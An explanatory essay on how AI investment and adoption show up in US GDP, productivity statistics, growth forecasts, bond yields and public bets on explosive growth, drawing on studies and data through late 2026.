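AI adds to GDP before anyone uses it, because GDP includes the construction of data centres. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Five companies' capital spending | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
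| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The totals are a rough guide to spending on data centres. They include Amazon's warehouses, and Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. But the totals leave out smaller builders such as xAI and CoreWeave, and including them would bring the 2026 figure to $843 billion.

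Spending adds to growth only while it is rising. A rise from 1.2 to 2.4 percent of GDP could add up to 1.2 points, but spending that then stays at 2.4 percent adds nothing more. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a similar figure from Torsten Slok. Goldman Sachs puts AI's net contribution at only about 0.1 points. Imports probably explain most of the difference.

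To calculate GDP, statisticians count all investment, including foreign equipment, and then subtract imports. Suppose 60 percent of what companies in an economy spend on data centres goes on imported chips and servers, and the economy produces $10 trillion of other goods and services a year.

| Year | Data-centre spending | Imported equipment | GDP | Growth if imports are ignored | Actual growth |
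|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $60 billion | $10,040 billion | – | – |
| 2 | $200 billion | $120 billion | $10,080 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 3 | $200 billion | $120 billion | $10,080 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $100 billion | $60 billion | $10,040 billion | −1.0% | −0.4% |

Imports offset 60 percent of the boost in year 2 and reduce the drag in year 4. If the machines prove useful, their services add to GDP later, wherever the chips came from.

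Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the upward revision partly to the AI buildout. In the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment rose at a 37.4 percent rate and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

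Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that computer and software investment added about as much to the quarter's growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly employs local workers.

Importing AI equipment does not in itself lower GDP. Statisticians subtract imports only to remove foreign goods they have already counted as investment or stocks, so if companies had not bought the equipment, both entries would have disappeared. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) is therefore mistaken in describing AI investment as a drag on American growth. It cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter. It also reports that buyers were hurrying to import before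 a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products took effect in December, which made the quarter unusual.

The national accounts don't report AI spending separately. Soto and colleagues approximate it by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade in computers. They count only part of that trade because households buy some of the imports. AI-related spending on this measure contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but its net contribution varied widely and was much smaller in quarters when imports jumped.

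Even if this sum were exact, it would not show how much the economy would have grown without AI. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that data centres are taking workers and materials from other projects. Investment in other buildings has fallen since the start of 2025, and computer prices rose at a 13.1 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026. Carollo and colleagues find that AI-related price rises have been large enough to affect overall inflation. AI has also raised demand through higher share prices, which Baker credits with much of the growth in consumer spending.

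Investment in AI equipment makes the productivity figures harder to interpret. Part of the measured pickup in labor productivity may come simply from workers having more equipment (capital deepening). If that equipment earns less than a normal return, the shortfall will appear as weak growth in total factor productivity.

Wachter and Wachter try to estimate how large a return companies must expect to justify spending this much. Before the boom, the companies spent $155 billion a year, which would maintain about $620 billion of capital if a quarter of it wore out each year. Their planned spending of $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027 is enough to increase that capital to about 2.7 times its earlier level. In Wachter and Wachter's model, firms expand this much only if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. The resulting gain in GDP ranges from 5 percent if productivity does not jump again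 to 58 percent if it jumps twice more.

The calculation measures what managers believe, and managers have been wrong before. In the 1990s, for example, telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Wachter and Wachter therefore treat the 2.7 as an upper bound on the true productivity gain, and they say the boom is visible in investment but not yet in productivity.

### More code, but less extra software

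AI's effect on productivity should show up first in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were not obviously worse. But developers with a target to meet can split their work into smaller pieces, and the number of changes doesn't measure whether customers got a better product.

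Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Work such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build probably now limits output, although each release may contain more improvements than before, in which case 30 percent would understate the gain. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so a 30 percent increase in its output would give GDP a one-time rise of about 0.6 percent. A 180 percent increase would raise GDP by up to 3.6 percent.

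Evidence from other office jobs is weaker still. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed. The paper ruled out average effects above 1 percent, a limit that a later version raised to 2 percent.

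Stable pay doesn't prove that output was flat, because employers may have kept the gains or workers may have taken more breaks. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could take on long jobs. Still, the 3 percent time saving helps explain why national effects are hard to find. If a third of a country's workers saved that much time and used all of it productively, output per hour would rise by about 1 percent in total.

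American executives are more positive. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that executives report higher productivity and expect further gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The measured gains are smaller than executives perceive. Most of them seem to come from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs, so forecasts like Acemoglu's may leave out the main way firms currently benefit.

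### From minutes saved to national output

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, is the best-known attempt to infer broader productivity gains from time savings in actual use. They used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional without AI. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and AI cut that time by about 80 percent.

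They then matched the conversations to tasks in the O*NET database, weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and each occupation by its total pay, and combined the results using Hulten's theorem. They concluded that AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years, if the whole economy adopted them within that decade.

The sum assumed that Claude succeeded at every task. In January 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index allowed for failures, which lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. An example shows why failures matter so much. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes alone and 12 with AI, but one AI report in three is useless and the analyst has to start again:

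12 + (1/3 × 60) = 32 minutes

The time saved drops from 80 percent to 47 percent, and to 30 percent if the analyst also spends 10 minutes checking every report. If such reports take up a quarter of the analyst's week, AI frees about 7.5 percent of the week instead of 20 percent.

Even the corrected estimate leaves out several things:

- People often check and edit an answer after the conversation ends, so the true savings are smaller.
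- People bring AI the cases it handles well. A lawyer who uses it for a simple contract may not save any time on a complicated one, though both count as the same task.
- Faster work on one task may only lengthen the queue for the next. Soto and colleagues give this as one reason why gains in experiments haven't shown up in national figures.
- Workers may not spend the time they save on more work, and firms have to pay for the AI and for reorganising around it.
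- Later models will do more, and AI may lead to new products or faster research. These omissions make the estimate too low.

Claude also estimated the times without seeing the person at work. The result is best read as the growth 2025 models could add if everything around them adapted. It does not measure growth that has already happened, so it is not comparable to the one-point pickup since 2023.

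### Which forecasts the figures fit

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI had perhaps added a total of half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019. He still expects growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. He says that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well, most have barely begun, and some have become less productive as they experiment, which is the dip in the J-curve.

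Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that TFP explained none of the productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that the 2026 figures implied a fall. His claim about 2025 is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's estimate that TFP rose 0.8 percent that year, and his claim about 2026 already looks out of date after the strong third quarter.

| View | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits less well |
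|---|---|---|
| Modest | The pickup began before AI spread; Danish workers' pay and hours hardly changed | Fast growth in the information sector; executives report gains from new products |
| Middle | Productivity is growing a point faster than in 2005–2022; heavy investment is coming before the gains | More capital and heavier use of resources explain over half of the increase |
| Transformative | Investment is doubling in a year; code changes at one firm doubled | Productivity is growing at about its average rate since 1947 |

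The evidence in the last column doesn't rule out any of the views, because their forecasts for 2026 hardly differ. Korinek and colleagues' formula implies that AI has raised TFP by about 0.25 percent in total so far (0.60 × 0.014 × 0.30) using the gain per use from their modest scenario, and by about 0.67 percent using the gain from their extreme scenario. The difference is 0.4 percent of output, only slightly more than the Bureau's December revision added to productivity in a single quarter.

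## How growth forecasts have been scored, priced and bet on

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth cover ten years or more, and even over that span ordinary ups and downs could hide the smaller effects. If growth in a given year is typically 1.5 percentage points away from its long-run average, a ten-year average is uncertain by about half a point (1.5 ÷ √10), several times the tenth of a point a year that Acemoglu gives as an upper limit. Nobody can observe the same economy without AI either, so a decade of national statistics could not confirm or refute his forecast. Forecasts of 10 percent growth are much easier to test, but few name a year. In September 2026 Musk made a smaller forecast for a specific year, about 4 percent growth in 2027.

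The statistics also change after publication. Economists expected a large upward revision to third-quarter productivity growth in December, but the actual revision was even larger, according to Mutikani. The choice of measure can matter even more. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that labour productivity rose about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, while total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how hard people and equipment were worked, rose 0.07 percent.

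A growth forecast also usually combines a prediction about AI with a prediction about how people and firms will use it. Someone who expects very capable AI but slow adoption might forecast 3 percent growth, and so might someone who expects mediocre AI that every firm uses. If growth turns out to be 3 percent, both forecasts will be correct, though at least one will be correct for the wrong reasons. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for growth forecasts at fixed levels of AI progress, but a forecast for rapid progress can only be scored if progress is rapid.

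### Forecasts of AI itself were too low

The predictions about AI are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

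| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
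| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Forecasters erred in both directions. Todd expected the leading AI companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Forecasts that failed badly are also easier to find in mathematics, where progress was fastest, than in fields where little changed.

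None of these rows measures GDP. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and says there hasn't been one. The errors shrink as the measures get closer to economic output. Todd's forecast for the mathematics test was too low by a factor of three, and the typical forecast for AI's share of work tasks by a factor of 1.4. In formulas like Acemoglu's, the gain is proportional to the amount of work AI is used for, so the smaller error is more relevant to growth.

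People who expect fast growth can fairly say that the sceptics misjudged the technology, since AI improved far more than expected. The sceptics can reply that the economy still grew at an ordinary pace, as they would predict because they think adoption is slow.

### Early growth forecasts

Few of the growth forecasts can be checked yet. Goldman Sachs' main forecast shows no increase until 2027, and its better-known 1.5-point estimate has no date by which it could be proved wrong. Penn Wharton forecast an effect of 0.01 points for 2025, which is far too small to detect.

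The optimistic example by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek implied nearly three extra percentage points of productivity growth a year. Productivity growth has so far risen by about one point, from all causes, so the example is behind schedule if the gains were supposed to arrive evenly from 2023. Epoch AI's default simulation shows the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which will almost certainly prove wrong, as its developers expected.

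Acemoglu's forecast could also be too low. At the high end, Korinek and colleagues' formula implies that by mid-2026 AI had already raised TFP by as much as Acemoglu allowed for in a decade. But that result comes from assumptions about how much people use AI and how much it helps them, not from measured output.

In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the sceptics were "winning on points", but noted that people who predict explosive growth had never made claims about 2026. That still seems right, although the lowest forecasts now seem less likely to be correct than they did then.

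### Nordhaus's warning signs

Another approach is to look for signs that should appear before growth explodes. The Yale economist William Nordhaus proposes six in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He starts from how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If they can do so easily, their share of the economy rises as they get cheaper. If they improve by 10 percent a year, they add half a percentage point to growth when their share is 5 percent and five points when it is 50 percent, even though the rate of invention has stayed the same.

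The process can be slow. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year. At that elasticity, if effective capital grows 10 percent a year faster than labour, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by only about 2 percent a year. At that rate, capital's share of income would take roughly 110 years to rise from a third to 80 percent, the level at which growth starts to speed up in one of Nordhaus's examples.

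Nordhaus found that four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous. The other two were weakly positive, but their trends put growth of 20 percent a year a century or more away. Newer figures allow only a partial update of the tests.

| Warning sign | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | Most estimates are between 0.3 and 0.7 |
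| Productivity growth speeds up | No | 2.3% a year since 2019, up from 1.5%, but close to the average since 1947 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Labour's share is at its lowest since at least 1947 |
| Capital grows faster than output, by a widening margin | No | Unclear, though AI investment has soared |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Yes, slowly | Probably rising with AI investment |
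| Productivity speeds up outside computing, a sign of hidden gains | No | Little sign that AI has caused a pickup |

The BLS reports that labour's share of output outside farming was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Nordhaus's theory predicts a low labour share, but higher profit margins can also cause one. The 52.7 percent figure is also far above the 20 percent that would correspond to a capital share of 80 percent.

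The tests would give good warning of a gradual change, but they would be much less useful if AI suddenly became able to do many more jobs, because they project past trends in computing. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth rises from ordinary rates to 15 percent in under four years, and most of Nordhaus's signs would appear during the boom rather than decades before it.

### What interest rates should show

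Financial markets could give an earlier signal, because investors act on what they expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if people expected AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up.

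Suppose someone lends $100 for ten years and expects her spending to grow with the economy. An extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer, and a common assumption is that it becomes worth a quarter as much when her spending doubles. The table shows how much she must get back for the loan to be worth making, ignoring any preference for spending sooner rather than later.

| What she expects | Repayment after ten years | Real interest rate |
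|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | $149 | 4.0% |
| A one-in-five chance of 10% growth, otherwise 2% | $176 | 5.8% |
| 10% growth | $673 | 21% |

Real rates are usually lower than the rate in the first row, so the differences between rows are more informative than the levels. Even a one-in-five chance of a ten-year boom adds almost two percentage points to the rate. A saver who thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year that AI will kill everyone also needs about one extra percentage point of interest, because she can spend the money only if she is alive.

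In an earlier post on the idea, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates apparently still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations in March 2026, when Halperin discussed why in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

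The theory has some support. Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates on medium-term loans. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or negative link.

### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tested the simple argument directly by looking at US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell on average, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks.

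To check whether the falls in yields were due to chance, they picked random dates in the same years and repeated the exercise 5,000 times. Yields rarely fell as much around the random dates as they had from 15 trading days before a real release to 15 after (p = 0.04 after correcting for the number of bonds tested). The evidence was weaker for a window twice as long (p = 0.13). They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected human-level AI sooner or later than before. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the expected date moved earlier, but not around the other 13.

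Investors therefore seem to react to AI news, but 30 events is a small sample, and dropping two or three can make the result statistically insignificant. Share prices showed no clear pattern, even for Nvidia, whose chips several of these companies use.

Investors' reasoning is much harder to infer. In the standard model, each release either lowered investors' expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. If the first explanation applied to all 30 releases, together they would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of the economy's usual growth rate. Faster-than-expected AI progress is unlikely to have made investors that pessimistic.

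One alternative is that the people who buy safe bonds don't expect to share in the boom. In the model in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent. But models of this kind can produce either result. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting transformative AI can push rates up well before the technology arrives.

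Government finances offer another explanation. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than spending, which makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth, if markets fully priced it in, would add $1.3 trillion to the debt's value and lower yields by about 0.7 points. On that estimate, about 0.01 points of extra growth would explain a 0.09-point fall in yields, which is about what they report around an earlier set of 17 releases. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against an American default, which should fall if investors think the debt is safer. Lower expected inflation could still account for part of the effect.

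In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". Getting more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable. But if AI also brings new things to buy, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them.

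These objections make interest rates a poor guide to how fast investors expect the economy to grow. Low rates are better evidence that most savers don't expect to become much richer themselves soon.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

A bet forces people to agree on what they are predicting. In August 2026, the economist Ben Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier.

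Because output per person is compared with its previous peak, recovery from a recession doesn't count by itself. Suppose a pandemic cuts output per person from 100 to 84, and a year later it is back to 99. That is growth of 18 percent, but people are still slightly poorer than before the pandemic. To count under the terms, output per person would have to reach 115.

Under the bet's other terms, only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, both sides wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. This clause on close results could matter. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total GDP grows 15.4 percent in a year. With population growth of half a percent, GDP per person would rise 14.8 percent, just short of the bet's threshold.

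MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000, odds of four to one, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 20 percent (0.2 × $40,000 = 0.8 × $10,000). People on his side presumably think the chance is higher and people on the other side think it is lower, so 20 percent isn't necessarily anyone's forecast. It also isn't a market price, because only five people agreed the bet, on social media.

Money may also be worth less to people after a boom, for the same reason that expected growth should raise interest rates. If everyone is twice as rich when MacAskill's side collects, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to them, his side needs a 33 percent chance of winning to break even. Moll could therefore accept these terms while thinking that chance was almost a third. Reputation also makes it harder to infer beliefs from the bet, as does a clause under which Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings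 to a charity that works on problems such as AI safety.

The bet also can't distinguish between most economists' forecasts. Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Moll would win at that rate, even though it is far above official forecasts, and he would also win if growth reached 12 percent. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) takes Moll's side but calls the disagreement genuine and important.

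### The bet on productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon made a bet much closer to the middle of the debate. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity outside farming grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who expects no revolution from AI, pointed out that the average for the 2010s was only 1.1 percent, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The bet is for $400, and Brynjolfsson calls it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

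Brynjolfsson is well ahead of Gordon. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, so it needs to average only about 0.8 percent from now on to bring the decade's average to 1.8 percent. He would win even if growth fell back to its pace in the 2010s. In August 2026, the 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66 percent chance. That now looks low, although a bad recession or a large downward revision could still let Gordon win.

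Brynjolfsson could win the bet even if he is wrong about AI. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts productivity growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2 percent a year and doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because AI investment was still small at the time. More people were also changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic eased. Daniel Rock, who developed the productivity J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, expects Brynjolfsson to win. But he thinks the AI effect now visible in the statistics probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to have had a visible effect.
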